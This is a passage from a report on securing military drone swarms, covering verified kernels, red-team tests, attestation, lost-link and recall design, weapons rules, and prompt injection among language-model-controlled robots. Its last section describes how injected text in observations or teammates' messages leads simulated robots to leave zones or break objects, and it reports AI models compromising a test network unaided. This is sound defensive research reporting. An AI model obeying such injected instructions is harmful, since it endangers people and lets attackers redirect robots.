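Direct memory access needs particular care in a drone, because cameras and radios often use it to move large amounts of data. Designers can add hardware that restricts which memory a device can reach, or prove that the device's software is correct. Timing leaks are harder to prevent. Sison (2026) cites tests in which software could not close certain leaks on some Intel-type and Arm processors. A leak can expose a key, but it doesn't let the attacker write to the flight controller's memory.

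The designers also have to choose the right permissions, because seL4 will let the camera software send orders to the flight computer if they permit it.

### The quadcopter and the helicopter

The US military's research agency, DARPA, tested this approach in its HACMS programme (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems). The tests used a modified hobby quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Professional hackers attacked each aircraft before and after engineers rebuilt its software.

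*A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) reports that the red team took over the original version of the quadcopter in several ways, including through its unencrypted communications. The team compromised the original version of the helicopter within an hour and could have crashed it or diverted it anywhere.

Boeing's engineers did most of the work on the helicopter. They first moved its mission software into a virtual machine, a simulated computer running on top of seL4. This added no security by itself, but it let them split the software into several virtual machines and then replace the most critical ones. They wrote the communication, encryption and mission-management parts in Ivory, a language that prevents common memory errors. They left the camera software on ordinary Linux, which they expected to have flaws.

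The red team had the design documents, the source code and the compiled programs, which is more than most enemies would have. According to DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025), the team had six weeks to attack the rebuilt helicopter and failed. DARPA then gave the team access to the camera's virtual machine, as if an earlier attack had succeeded there. The team had full administrator rights inside the virtual machine but couldn't reach any other part of the helicopter.

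In February 2017, the helicopter flew near Mesa, Arizona, while under attack. A virus from a compromised USB device tried to spread from the data recorder to other mission software, and malicious camera software tried to change the route. The attacks compromised some subsystems but didn't affect flight safety, and the safety pilot never touched the controls.

The red team's final report said the aircraft resisted "most forms of attack". DARPA's 2025 account makes a stronger claim, that the hackers were mathematically guaranteed to stay in the camera partition. That guarantee covers the kernel, under its assumptions, but the helicopter also depended on unproven software. Its flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system, and relied on the mission computer to shield it. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* acknowledges that the argument from the kernel's proofs to the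 security of the whole aircraft was still informal. The tests are strong evidence that isolation can contain a skilled attacker within one aircraft, but neither aircraft was part of a group.

### DARPA's work in 2025 and 2026

A current DARPA programme, PROVERS, develops tools that let ordinary engineers design software suited to proof and repair the proofs when the software changes. *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, 2025) reports that a PROVERS team at Collins Aerospace ran the company's software for coordinating several drones on seL4 and completed a simulated surveillance mission.

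The software ran unchanged, which shows that a company can adopt seL4 without rewriting everything. However, mission planning, collision avoidance and the connection to the autopilot shared one virtual machine, so an attacker who got into it could probably still steer the drone. Two other applications ran outside seL4 because they didn't fit on the single processor core it used. The team plans to add firewalls, a monitor for unusual behaviour and support for several cores.

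DARPA is also moving the tools onto aircraft already in service. In June 2025, DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* named the Air Force's MQ-9 Reaper as the first weapon in its Capstone programme, which will measure how much security the tools add and how much time, money and expertise they need. Each project lasts about two years, so the Reaper's results are unlikely before mid-2027. DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* describes a related plan for smaller projects, in which a red team attacks each system before and after the changes. Those results would show how well the approach works on equipment not designed for it.

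### Signed start-up and updates

Besides isolation, which limits what an attacker can reach, a machine can use signed start-up to limit how long the attacker can stay. The processor contains a small program that nobody can alter and a copy of the maker's public key or a fingerprint of that key. When the machine starts, this program checks the signature on the next piece of software before running it. That software checks the piece after it, and so on up to the mission software. If an attacker has altered any piece, the machine either blocks it or loads a backup copy.

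The machine checks updates in the same way. It also needs a version counter that can only increase, because otherwise an attacker could install an old version with a genuine signature and a known flaw. If the maker requires signatures from two people with separate keys, one stolen key isn't enough to get a false update past this check.

A restart removes an attacker's code if it is only in the machine's working memory. But the signed software still has the flaw that let the attacker in, so the attacker can break in the same way again.

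### Attestation of one machine and of a swarm

Signed start-up protects the machine itself, while attestation lets another machine check it from a distance. The checker sends a random number, and protected code on the member calculates:

response = MAC(key, random number + hash of the member's software)

A message authentication code (MAC) is a short code that only a holder of the key can compute. The checker knows the key and the approved software's hash, so it can calculate the correct response and compare it with the member's. The random number stops the member from replaying an old response. Hardware must protect the key and the code that reads the software, or compromised software could use them to give the correct response.

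Checking each member individually takes longer as a group grows. SEDA, which Asokan, Brasser and colleagues introduced in 2015, was the first scheme to check a whole swarm together. The request spreads from one member to its neighbours in a tree, and each member checks those directly below it. Members add up the results as they send them back up the tree, so the operator receives only the number of members that answered and the number that passed. If each member checks two others, a tree with ten levels covers 1,023 members.

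SEDA assumes that attackers change software but don't open the machines. An attacker who extracts a member's key can falsify the result for every member below it in the tree. The links also have to stay connected while the check runs, which is difficult for drones that keep changing neighbours.

Later schemes address these weaknesses separately. In 2016, Ibrahim and colleagues proposed DARPA (not the US agency), in which members regularly confirm one another's presence. Opening a machine usually means taking it offline for a while, so a long absence suggests capture, though in a war it may also mean that the enemy is jamming the member. SANA, from the same year, uses signatures that members can combine but can't forge for one another, so a compromised relay can block results but not falsify them. In 2018, Ambrosin and colleagues proposed PADS, which replaces the tree with a consensus procedure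 and suits groups whose links change. The evidence for these schemes comes mainly from small prototypes and simulations.

All of them share a limitation of the basic check, which usually covers only stored program code at one moment, so an attacker may hide malware in working memory, or remove it before a check and restore it afterwards. Attestation for seL4 is also at an early stage. According to seL4's 2026 summit abstracts, researchers at the German institute Fraunhofer AISEC were still adding initial attestation support for virtual machines on server processors.

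### A backup controller

A drone can also carry a simple backup controller that takes over if the main one behaves dangerously. Lui Sha described this design, called Simplex, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). The main controller can be complex and hard to verify, because a small monitor checks whether the backup could still bring the drone to safety and switches to it before that becomes impossible.

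The monitor has to act early. Suppose a drone flies towards a forbidden area at 20 metres per second, the switch takes 0.2 seconds, and the backup can brake at 4 metres per second squared. The distance it needs is:

20 × 0.2 + 20² / (2 × 4) = 4 + 50 = 54 metres

If the monitor doesn't act until the drone is 40 metres from the boundary, the drone will cross it whatever the backup does. Running the monitor and backup in partitions separate from the main software makes them much more useful against attackers, because an attacker who controls the main software can't switch them off. In 2017, Yoon and colleagues built a prototype of this kind, VirtualDrone, which ran the ordinary controller in a virtual machine and a trusted one outside it.

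The backup enforces only the limits that its designers set. A compromised controller can fly the aircraft to the wrong village at a safe height and speed without triggering the backup. The monitor also relies on sensors, so a false satellite position could make it fail to notice the boundary or brake for no reason. In a close formation, sudden braking could cause a collision unless the backup also accounts for the neighbours' positions.

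A backup that lands the drone safely still ends its mission. In *An Uncrewed Aerial Vehicle Attack Scenario and Trustworthy Repair Architecture* (2016), Highnam, Angstadt and colleagues proposed detecting a diverted drone from its flight data and automatically planning a new route around the attacker's antenna. They described the design but didn't test it.

### Keys in a captured machine

Once an enemy has captured a member and can take it apart, the assumption that nobody has tampered with the hardware no longer holds. One seL4 summit talk covered the Throwbot 3, a small reconnaissance robot that police and soldiers throw into dangerous places. The robot is light, so an enemy can easily carry it off and take it apart. The company DornerWorks is using seL4 to harden the robot's controls and protect its data.

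Designers can keep a member's key in a secure chip that signs messages but never releases the key. An enemy who captures a working drone can still make it sign false messages, but can't easily copy its identity onto other machines. A well-equipped laboratory may eventually extract the key, so the force still needs to cancel it.

A drone can also erase its keys when someone opens its case or when it has been out of contact for a set time. A short time limit protects the keys better, but lets an enemy disable healthy drones by jamming them until they erase their keys. Replacing message keys often and deleting the old ones protects earlier traffic, because an enemy who recorded it can't decrypt it with a key taken later.

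Giving each pair of members its own key limits what one capture exposes. A force of 40 would have 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 keys, and a captured member would hold 39 of them, or 5%.

### How AI changes the balance

AI now finds and exploits flaws, and it helps people write proofs. The evidence comes from ordinary computer networks and software, not drones, so it shows what attackers and defenders can do in general but doesn't measure the risk to a particular fleet.

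In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that the two OpenAI models compromised its hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run. The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted vulnerability. However, it had no active defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. At that price, an attacker could afford to examine the software of many different drones, though a drone with a brief radio connection gives an intruder fewer ways to attack it than a company network does.

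The number of known flaws is also rising fast. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports more than 100,000 by mid-November, an increase that the security company VulnCheck attributes mostly to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so defenders face about twice as many exploited flaws.

Defenders can use the same tools to find flaws first, but fixing them takes longer than finding them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) cites a count of 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, with 4,866 more reported to maintainers. Drone operators must also install each fix on machines that may be in the field.

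Proof avoids much of this race because it rules out whole classes of flaws before anyone looks for them, and AI is reducing the work it takes. A system built by He and colleagues, which combines a language model with automated proof tools, proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a seL4 benchmark. People had already stated and proved those theorems, so the result doesn't show whether AI can help decide what to prove.

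*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a much larger project, in which researchers and AI agents verified the whole kernel of xv6, a small operating system for teaching, in 102 days. The proof has about 1.6 million lines, roughly 240 for each of the kernel's 6,657 lines of code. A computer checks the proof, so nobody has to read it all. The researchers still had to design the overall approach and state the right theorem, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

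AI probably favours attackers for now where drones run a lot of unverified software, because finding a flaw is faster than repairing a fleet. AI also makes the HACMS red-team results less reassuring, since it might find a weakness that people missed in six weeks. The proof of the kernel doesn't lose value in this way, because it covers every possible input.

### False data and valid orders

A verified kernel controls which parts may communicate, but it can't verify that their messages are true. Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) explains that the Little Bird helicopter's camera can lock on to a place on the ground and calculate its coordinates, and that the helicopter then circles that place. An attacker confined to the camera software could therefore influence the flight by sending false coordinates through a permitted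 channel. The mission software checks the camera's data and can reject a position outside the mission area, but it may accept one that is 300 metres off.

Harmful orders sent with valid keys are an even harder problem. Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorised user may give any command, including one that destroys the aircraft, because designers can't know in advance what a military operator will need to do. If an attacker takes over that user's identity, they write, "no straightforward mitigation is possible". Restricting each control station's permissions reduces the damage. They used automated proof tools to check that the Little Bird's control protocol would ignore commands from a station without the right level of authority, but an attacker with the commander's keys would have that authority.

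Isolation can even make a false report look more trustworthy to the rest of a group. In the quadcopter's design, the camera software sends its image-recognition results through the encryption part, which protects them with genuine keys. If an attacker removes a vehicle from the results before encryption, the encryption part still works as designed, and the receiver gets a properly authenticated message that the road is empty.

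## Does more autonomy make a force safer from cyberattack or more exposed?

More autonomy makes a force harder to stop by jamming. It protects the force from forged orders only if members stop accepting orders after launch, and then nobody can recall them. It doesn't help against malware installed before launch or false data from another member, and it removes the person who might have doubted a false but authenticated report, such as one that a road was empty. Autonomy is probably worth these risks for a short flight with one warhead, but probably not for a long patrol with many weapons.

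### The argument for acting alone

The argument for more autonomy begins with the weakness of the command link. Losey (2023), in *Military must train to fight when communications break down*, quotes Andrew Metrick of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, as saying that American forces should "take it as a given" that their communications will fail in places. Matt Farmer, a US Army doctrine analyst, expected such conditions for the next five to seven years. Neither argued that machines should choose their own targets, but Vignard, in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2017 paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, notes that some people cite jamming as a reason to build more autonomous weapons, because such weapons would make an arsenal more resilient.

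*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) sets out, then rejects, a second version of the argument, in which an operator could deliberately cut the command link so that hackers can't use it. A forged order can't reach a member whose radio is off, and an attacker who captures the control station can't control members already in flight.

These two benefits need different designs. A member that can act alone and still accepts radio orders will keep working under jamming, but it will also obey a forged order that passes its checks. Only a member that ignores the radio is safe from forged orders as well as jamming, and nobody can call it back.

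Ukrainian forces may have used drones that attack without a communications link. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, that ten drones did this near Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024. They reportedly cut their link, searched for Russian soldiers and killed them without a person approving the attacks. Ukraine's government hasn't confirmed this, and the article doesn't give fear of hacking as the reason for cutting the link.

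### The argument for keeping a person involved

Scharre separates the chance that a weapon fails from the harm it can do before someone corrects it. That harm depends on how powerful the weapon is, how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel and how long people take to stop it. Identical machines share flaws, so a commander has to add up the harm that all of them could do at once. These factors give a rough upper limit on the number of wrongful attacks:

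wrongful attacks ≤ N × min(m, r × t)

Here N is the number of members with the flaw, m is the number of munitions each carries, r is how often each can attack, and t is the time until someone stops them.

Suppose forty drones carry four munitions each, and each drone can attack once every five minutes. If an operator stops them after ten minutes, they can make at most 40 × 2 = 80 wrongful attacks. If nobody can stop them, the limit is 40 × 4 = 160. In this example, cutting the command link has to more than halve the chance of a takeover to reduce the expected harm. Scharre doubts that cutting the link would usually be worthwhile, because malware can still get in during maintenance, for example from a USB drive.

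Autonomy also needs more software. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has sometimes cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. Even at those lower rates, a million extra lines would contain 100 to 500 errors. Most would be useless to an attacker, but designers can't isolate autonomy software as thoroughly as they can a camera, because it has to steer the machine or choose its targets.

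Thousands of soldiers are also very unlikely to make the same mistake at the same moment, while identical machines may. A soldier who hears a radio order to attack friendly troops would probably take it for a trick. A machine has no such common sense and would reject the order only if its designers had anticipated the case.

The evidence that people make good safeguards is mixed. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. In the first case, the system misidentified a Tornado as a missile and the operator authorised the shot. In the second, a false missile track appeared and the operator switched the battery to "ready", which allowed it to fire automatically, and it hit a US Navy F/A-18. People didn't prevent either error, but they regained control before one error led to a series of them. Scharre's case for a human safeguard rests mainly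 on this ability to prevent further errors.

A cyberattack may be harder to recognise than a downed aircraft, and crews in Pentagon tests missed some attacks. Vignard adds that learning software sometimes makes surprising but sensible moves, and operators who get used to these stop treating surprising behaviour as a sign that something is wrong.

### How autonomy affects each type of attack

| Attack | What autonomy improves | What autonomy worsens |
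|---|---|---|
| Jamming the command link | The mission continues | Nobody can stop a mission that has gone wrong |
| Forged orders, or a captured control station | Members are safe only if they no longer accept orders | Members that accept no orders can't receive a genuine recall |
| Spoofed satellite navigation | Little, unless members also navigate by other means | Nobody compares the flight with other information |
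| False data from a compromised member | Nothing | Members act on it without outside review |
| Malware installed before launch | Malware can't receive new instructions if the radio is off | The whole fleet may act before anyone notices |
| Images or objects that fool recognition software | Nothing | The software's mistake becomes the decision |

Autonomy protects best against attacks that arrive by radio during the mission. Jamming is routine in Ukraine, while no public case shows an attacker subverting a team through one compromised member, so a commander there has good reason to accept more autonomy. That could change if autonomy spreads, because an enemy who can no longer stop drones by jamming has more reason to attack their suppliers and update servers, where autonomy gives little protection.

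A person can also stay involved without a long-range link. Scharre suggests placing the controller in a nearby vehicle, with a short-range radio that resists jamming. The drone would send an image of each target and wait for approval. A 10-kilobyte image would take 16 to 21 seconds to send over the slow protected radio that Rebolo and colleagues tested. That is fast enough for a parked radar but probably too slow for a moving truck. This arrangement also brings the controller closer to the enemy, and someone who steals the controller's cryptographic keys could approve targets too.

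### Trusting a weapon that is out of contact

Vignard asks how operators would know that a weapon out of contact was working correctly and had not been compromised. They can't know while it is out of contact, though they have evidence from before launch and may get more when contact resumes.

Before launch, signed start-up and attestation can show that a member loaded the approved software, but that software may contain dormant malware or an unknown flaw. Vignard gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw that went undiscovered in many of the world's computers for nearly two and a half years.

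The longer a member is away, the more time an attacker has. Suppose the chance of compromise is 0.5% in each hour:

chance of compromise after h hours = 1 − 0.995ʰ

After two and a half hours the chance is about 1.2%, and after two days it is about 21%. The hourly rate is invented, and it should be lower for a member with its radio off. Such a member may still receive satellite signals, look at scenes the enemy has arranged and listen to its neighbours, though.

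If members report at set times and pass an attestation check, operators spend less time unsure whether one has been compromised. They know the state of the software the check covers, as of the last report. A missed report is ambiguous because the member may have crashed, been jammed or been taken over. Each report also gives the enemy a transmission to detect.

Vignard also asks whether operators could repair, recall or shut down a distant weapon if they discovered a flaw after launch. They could do none of these with a member that receives no messages, so the only protection left is whatever its designers built in.

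Operators may not learn much afterwards either. Small Wars Journal points out that drones without a data link may leave few logs or videos, and a drone that explodes on its target destroys whatever it recorded. An army that can't tell a malfunction from an attack may have to ground every weapon of the affected type while it investigates, as Vignard predicted in 2017. The German armed forces did this with their Quantum Systems drones in 2026, on much less evidence of harm.

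### What an attacker gains from each lost-link behaviour

An attacker who knows what a member does when it loses its command link can make it do that by jamming the link with a strong enough transmitter.

| Behaviour | What the attacker gains | What reduces the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Return | An unwatched area, and a flight path that leads to the launch site | A separate landing place and varied routes |
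| Wait | A target that stays in one place while its battery drains | A time limit and a reserve for the flight home |
| Land | A machine to examine, perhaps with working keys | Keys that the machine erases or never releases |
| Continue | A mission that its owner can't stop | Fixed limits on area, time and weapons |

Returning depends on navigation, so although it looks safest, an attacker who also spoofs the satellite signal may lead the member to the wrong place, as Iran says it did with the RQ-170.

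If a drone waits whenever it loses its command link, an attacker can cut its working time by jamming the link. A drone with 40 minutes of flight time that works 12 minutes from its base needs 24 minutes for travel, which leaves 16 for work and waiting. If it waits as long as it safely can, 16 minutes of jamming use up all of that time. If it goes home after five minutes without a link, it saves battery, but five minutes of jamming are enough to end the mission. Designers also need to decide whether a brief reconnection restarts the five-minute count. If it does, intermittent jamming can keep the drone waiting until its battery forces it home.

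A force that continues its mission when jamming cuts its command link gives the jammer the least advantage, provided the mission is sound. If an attacker has already tricked the operator into sending the force to the wrong village, jamming stops the operator from correcting the mistake.

In a group, the attacker may gain more by jamming only some of the members. Suppose a team of seven has two compromised members and uses a broadcast procedure that needs 2F + 1 members to withstand F compromised ones. The team is safe, because withstanding two takes five members. If jamming sends four honest members home, only one honest member remains with the two compromised ones, which stay because the attacker decides whether they follow the lost-link rule. The group could instead abandon its shared task once more than F members report losing the link. A jammer could trigger that rule, although the compromised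 members couldn't do so by themselves.

#### Whether a member may still fire

Where a member flies and whether it may use weapons are separate choices. Scharre describes three rules for weapons when the link fails:

- Under a fail-safe rule, the member attacks only targets that a person approved earlier, and defends itself only by non-lethal means such as jamming.
- Under a fail-dangerous rule, it may also use limited lethal force to defend itself.
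- Under a fail-deadly rule, it may also attack new targets that it finds for itself.

An attacker can exploit each rule differently. Jamming a fail-safe force protects every target that the operator hadn't yet approved. An attacker who makes a harmless vehicle look like a threat may get a member of a fail-dangerous force to shoot at it. Jamming a fail-deadly force removes the supervisor, so any false data that follows can lead directly to an attack.

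For a short strike, it is probably best for a jammed member to continue under a fail-safe rule. It flies on to a target that a person has chosen, as a cruise missile does, but may not attack anything else. This doesn't work for a force sent to search for targets, which is the kind of mission for which armies most want autonomy.

### Recall orders

A recall order can stop a force that is acting on false data or a forged command. But an attacker who forges a recall order takes a properly working force out of the fight without firing a shot, and this is easier to do when the force accepts recalls more easily. Scharre and Vignard treat recall as a safeguard and give little attention to its misuse.

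Suppose three officers each hold a separate recall key. Each has an 80% chance of reaching the force when needed, and an attacker has a 5% chance of stealing each key. If all these chances are independent, the results depend on how many keys the force requires:

| Keys required | Genuine recall succeeds | Attacker can forge a recall |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 99.2% | 14.3% |
| Any two of three | 89.6% | 0.7% |
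| All three | 51.2% | 0.01% |

Requiring two keys cuts the risk of forgery to about a twentieth but lowers reliability by about ten percentage points. The choice also depends on which failure does more harm. A force of unarmed scouts can require all three keys, because little happens if a recall fails and the force flies on. For a heavily armed force, an unnecessary recall may do much less harm than a failed one. The calculation overstates how reliable a genuine recall is, though, because a jammer may block all three officers at once.

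A stop order can also be designed to do less. A genuine order can reverse a forged order to hold fire, because the drones stay in place, but a forged order to land may let the enemy capture them. It therefore makes sense to require one key for "hold fire" and two for "land".

An attacker who controls a member's main software can make the member ignore a recall order. The order therefore has to reach a separate part that can cut power to the weapons or switch to a backup controller.

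A force can avoid the problem of a blocked recall by requiring its members to have permission to keep attacking, which the operator renews every ten minutes, for example. If the operator stops renewing it, the attacks end within ten minutes, even under jamming. But a jammer can now stop an uncompromised force in the same ten minutes by blocking the renewals, and an attacker who has taken over the control station can keep renewing the permission. A longer interval helps the force fight through jamming but also gives a hijacked force more time to do harm.

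### Limits set before launch

Limits on area, time, targets and number of weapons reduce harm without needing a link. Scharre illustrates this with weapons that find enemy radars. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. The Harpy, a drone that crashes into its target, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If the same fault made both mistake a friendly radar for a hostile one, the Harpy would have over thirty times as long to find one. Either could hit only one wrong target, but a reusable drone with the same sensor and several missiles could keep attacking until it ran out of them.

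Limits can therefore matter more than supervision. In the earlier example, forty supervised drones could make up to 80 wrongful attacks. Twelve drones with two munitions each could make at most 24, even if nobody could stop them.

The limits help against a cyberattack only if the attacker can't change them. A forged MAVLink message, for example, can move a drone's geofence. A safer design lets radio messages tighten a limit but never loosen it. A forged message could then end a mission early but couldn't extend it.

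Some limits are also harder to defeat than others. No message can give a member more munitions or fuel. A time limit holds if it runs on the member's clock and a part of the computer that the main software can't alter, but not if it relies on satellite time that an attacker can spoof. An area limit is weaker, because a spoofed position can defeat it. A limit on targets is weaker still, because a rule such as attacking only tanks depends on software that recognises tanks, and Vignard notes that attackers can alter the input to such software in ways people don't notice.

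Strict limits make drones less effective. A drone that can search for only ten minutes will miss a radar that switches on after fifteen, and commanders under pressure will want to set wide limits.

### What the rules require

The main American rule is DoD Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) noted in 2012 that the directive was written partly to reduce failures caused by degraded communications and enemy cyberattack. To keep unauthorised parties from taking control, it requires anti-tamper protection and cybersecurity measures that match the harm that could follow, but it doesn't set a measurable standard for how much protection is enough.

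The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander intended, and otherwise to stop or ask the operator. A weapon that has lost its link can't ask, so it has to stop. The 2012 version also bars uncrewed machines with semi-autonomous weapons from selecting new targets when communications fail, which matches Scharre's fail-safe rule. Fully autonomous weapons may select new targets without a link, but most need approval from senior officials first. Outsiders can't easily judge how well these rules work, because the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through review, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

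On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. According to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026), one aim is to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command, which a force under an enemy's control would not. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that he was concerned a rushed revision could shorten testing or weaken human judgment over the use of force. The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for a narrower update of the directive's definitions. The deadline was 3 September, and it isn't clear from public reporting whether the Pentagon met it.

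Congress may write stricter requirements into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft in June that would require human supervision, a way to intervene or terminate, and a fail-safe that allows manual control. Weapons would also have to record how they selected targets, which would help investigators if the records survived. The draft would not solve the problem of recall, because an attacker can also try to use a remote way to terminate a weapon. It would also rely on the Pentagon's test office to check that weapons work against enemies who adapt, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

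International rules are looser. In 2019, states discussing autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted eleven guiding principles. Under one of them, states that develop such weapons should consider safeguards against hacking and false data. In 2023 their expert group agreed that states should, where necessary, limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation. The talks had produced no binding rules by August 2026, and a review conference was due that November. Small Wars Journal reports that the United States, China and Russia tend to resist binding rules.

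## What changes when language models direct the robots?

If a language model plans a robot's actions, an attacker can redirect the robot by getting the model to read text containing malicious instructions. The robot may then pass those instructions to its teammates in an ordinary message. Malware that spreads between robots relies on a flaw that a developer can fix, but this attack relies on the model's normal function of acting on what it reads. The team experiments described below all ran in simulation, so they show that the attack is possible but not how often it would work in the field.

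### How a message becomes an order

A language model takes in text and writes text. When it directs a robot, its input usually combines the operator's task, a description of what the sensors detect, earlier conversation and messages from other robots. Software converts the model's output into a movement command or a message to a teammate. Vision-language models also accept images, so a printed sign in front of the camera can become part of the input.

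A MAVLink message has a field that shows whether it is an order or a report, but a language model receives everything as one stream, in which nothing reliably separates orders from information. An attacker can therefore plant text that the model follows as an instruction, a technique called prompt injection. Digital signatures don't prevent this, because a robot in the team that has accepted the text will sign it with its genuine key when passing it on.

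*When Coordination Becomes a Threat* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a robot may refuse a harmful request from a stranger but accept it when a teammate repeats it as a progress report or a warning. Some robots on sale already use language models. Unitree's technical staff told the researchers that the Go2-Air robot dogs the company sells in China use the Qwen3 model.

### Where the attacks enter

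*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 records of attacks and 61 of defences up to 15 August 2026. It sorts attacks by the first thing the attacker corrupts, because the same technique can enter in several ways. The table shows seven of the review's twelve entry points, and one record can count in several rows.

| Where the attack enters | Example | Attacks (of 58) | Defences (of 61) |
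|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and model files | Hidden behaviour that someone plants before delivery | 16 | 12 |
| The operator's instructions | A request worded to get around safety rules | 15 | 8 |
| Memory and retrieved documents | A false entry that the robot rereads on later tasks | 2 | 2 |
| Text and objects in the scene | A sign that the robot obeys | 10 | 5 |
| Raw sensor signals | A pattern that distorts what the camera detects | 29 | 20 |
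| Commands that the model issues | Altered coordinates or speeds | 29 | 46 |
| Messages between robots | A false claim from a teammate | 4 | 4 |

Three quarters of the defences cover the commands the model issues. A check at that point can stop a dangerous movement, but it may not detect that a safe-looking movement is based on a teammate's false claim. The counts reflect how much attention researchers have given each area, and Liu and colleagues warn against taking the small number of studies on robot-to-robot messages as a sign of low risk.

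Some argue that designers should assume that some members are compromised and may be working together. In a fleet, one robot's output becomes another's input, so a planner that treats its teammates as trusted sensors lets an attacker move from one robot to the next, even if every robot is strongly protected.

### From software agents to robots

Researchers first studied this kind of spread among software agents, which exchange text but have no bodies. In a review of this work, Huang and colleagues credit *Prompt Infection* and *Agent Smith* with showing that harmful instructions can copy themselves from agent to agent through messages and memory. *NetSafe* examined how the spread depends on which agents are connected. Other studies found that subtle errors by one faulty agent can spoil the work of later agents.

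These text-only results show that an instruction can spread, but not whether a robot could carry it out. The robot may lack a skill the plan requires or be unable to reach the location. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend counting corrupted plans separately from harmful physical outcomes, since counting every failure to refuse as a successful attack overstates the danger.

#### Spread through a team's messages

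*Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an outsider could make a simulated team of robots act unsafely by talking to only one of them. The robots patrolled a warehouse, worked in a hospital or escorted a dangerous load. Unsafe actions included leaving an assigned zone and filming in a private area.

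The researchers counted 832 unsafe events. The robot that the attacker spoke to set off 320 of them directly, and messages forwarded by other robots set off the remaining 512 (61.5%). In 44.2% of the events, the attacker's influence had travelled at least three steps.

A model's resistance to direct requests poorly predicted the team's safety. GPT-5.1, the newest model in the test, scored 100 out of 100 for security when the researchers tested one robot alone. In the patrol team, it scored 0.62 for infectiousness, a 0-to-1 measure of how far the other robots broke their rules that gives more weight to indirect spread. Newer models may resist better, but a single-robot test wouldn't establish that.

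#### The effect of team structure

The same group then compared ways of organising a team. In one task, six robot dogs and three drones patrolled a warehouse, and the attacker tried to make each robot leave its zone. In one arrangement, a central model proposed a plan and the robots settled the details among themselves. In the other, the robots reported to the central model, which made the final decision. The table shows how many robots left their zones, averaged over five runs, when their instructions included safety rules.

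| Model | Outsider, robots settle details | Outsider, central model decides | Compromised member, robots settle details | Compromised member, central model decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 8.8 of 9 | 1.4 of 9 | 6 of 8 | 4.6 of 8 |
| GPT-4o | 6.2 of 9 | 1.8 of 9 | 0 of 8 | 0.6 of 8 |
| Qwen3 | 8.8 of 9 | 0.6 of 9 | 3.6 of 8 | 0.8 of 8 |

Having a central model make the decisions protected the team well against an outsider, but less reliably against a compromised member, which could send the model false reports in the normal format. The attackers in this study couldn't take over the central model, which would be the most valuable target in a real force.

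Teams with no central model had the worst average results, but Huang and colleagues tested them on different tasks, which may explain part of the difference. The comparison in the table is stronger evidence that structure matters.

#### Robots that share one model call

Some designs save effort by having one model choose every robot's next action in a single call. *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) tested this with GPT-4o-mini and simulated robots putting food in a fridge. The researchers added false text to one robot's observations so that it would break two objects. Its teammate joined in during all five runs, though its own observations were unaltered. In three of the runs, the team also finished its assigned task, so an operator who checked only the fridge would not have noticed the attack.

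The attack worked only from the robot listed first in the input to the one listed second. The cause is unclear. The researchers suggest that the model has already chosen the first robot's action before it reaches the second robot's text, but in a single call the model receives all the text before it writes anything. Designers shouldn't rely on the order for protection.

When each robot had its own model call, the clean teammate misbehaved in none of five runs, compared with three of five in a repeat of the shared design. This is encouraging, but at 95% confidence the true rate could still be as high as 45%. The robots also still shared a memory. A false warning written to suit the teammate's own task entered that memory in all five runs, affected the teammate's stated reasons in four and led the teammate to break an object in one.

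The researchers inserted the text directly into the robot's data instead of having a camera read it, so they treat their success rates as an upper limit.

### Why numerical filters don't carry over

The W-MSR filter drops the extreme values and averages the rest, but sentences have no highest or lowest. Similar wording is also a poor measure of agreement, since two reports that differ only by the word "not" have opposite meanings, and two honest reports of one event may share hardly any words. Plans can't be averaged safely either. If one robot proposes passing an obstacle on the left and another on the right, the average path leads into the obstacle.

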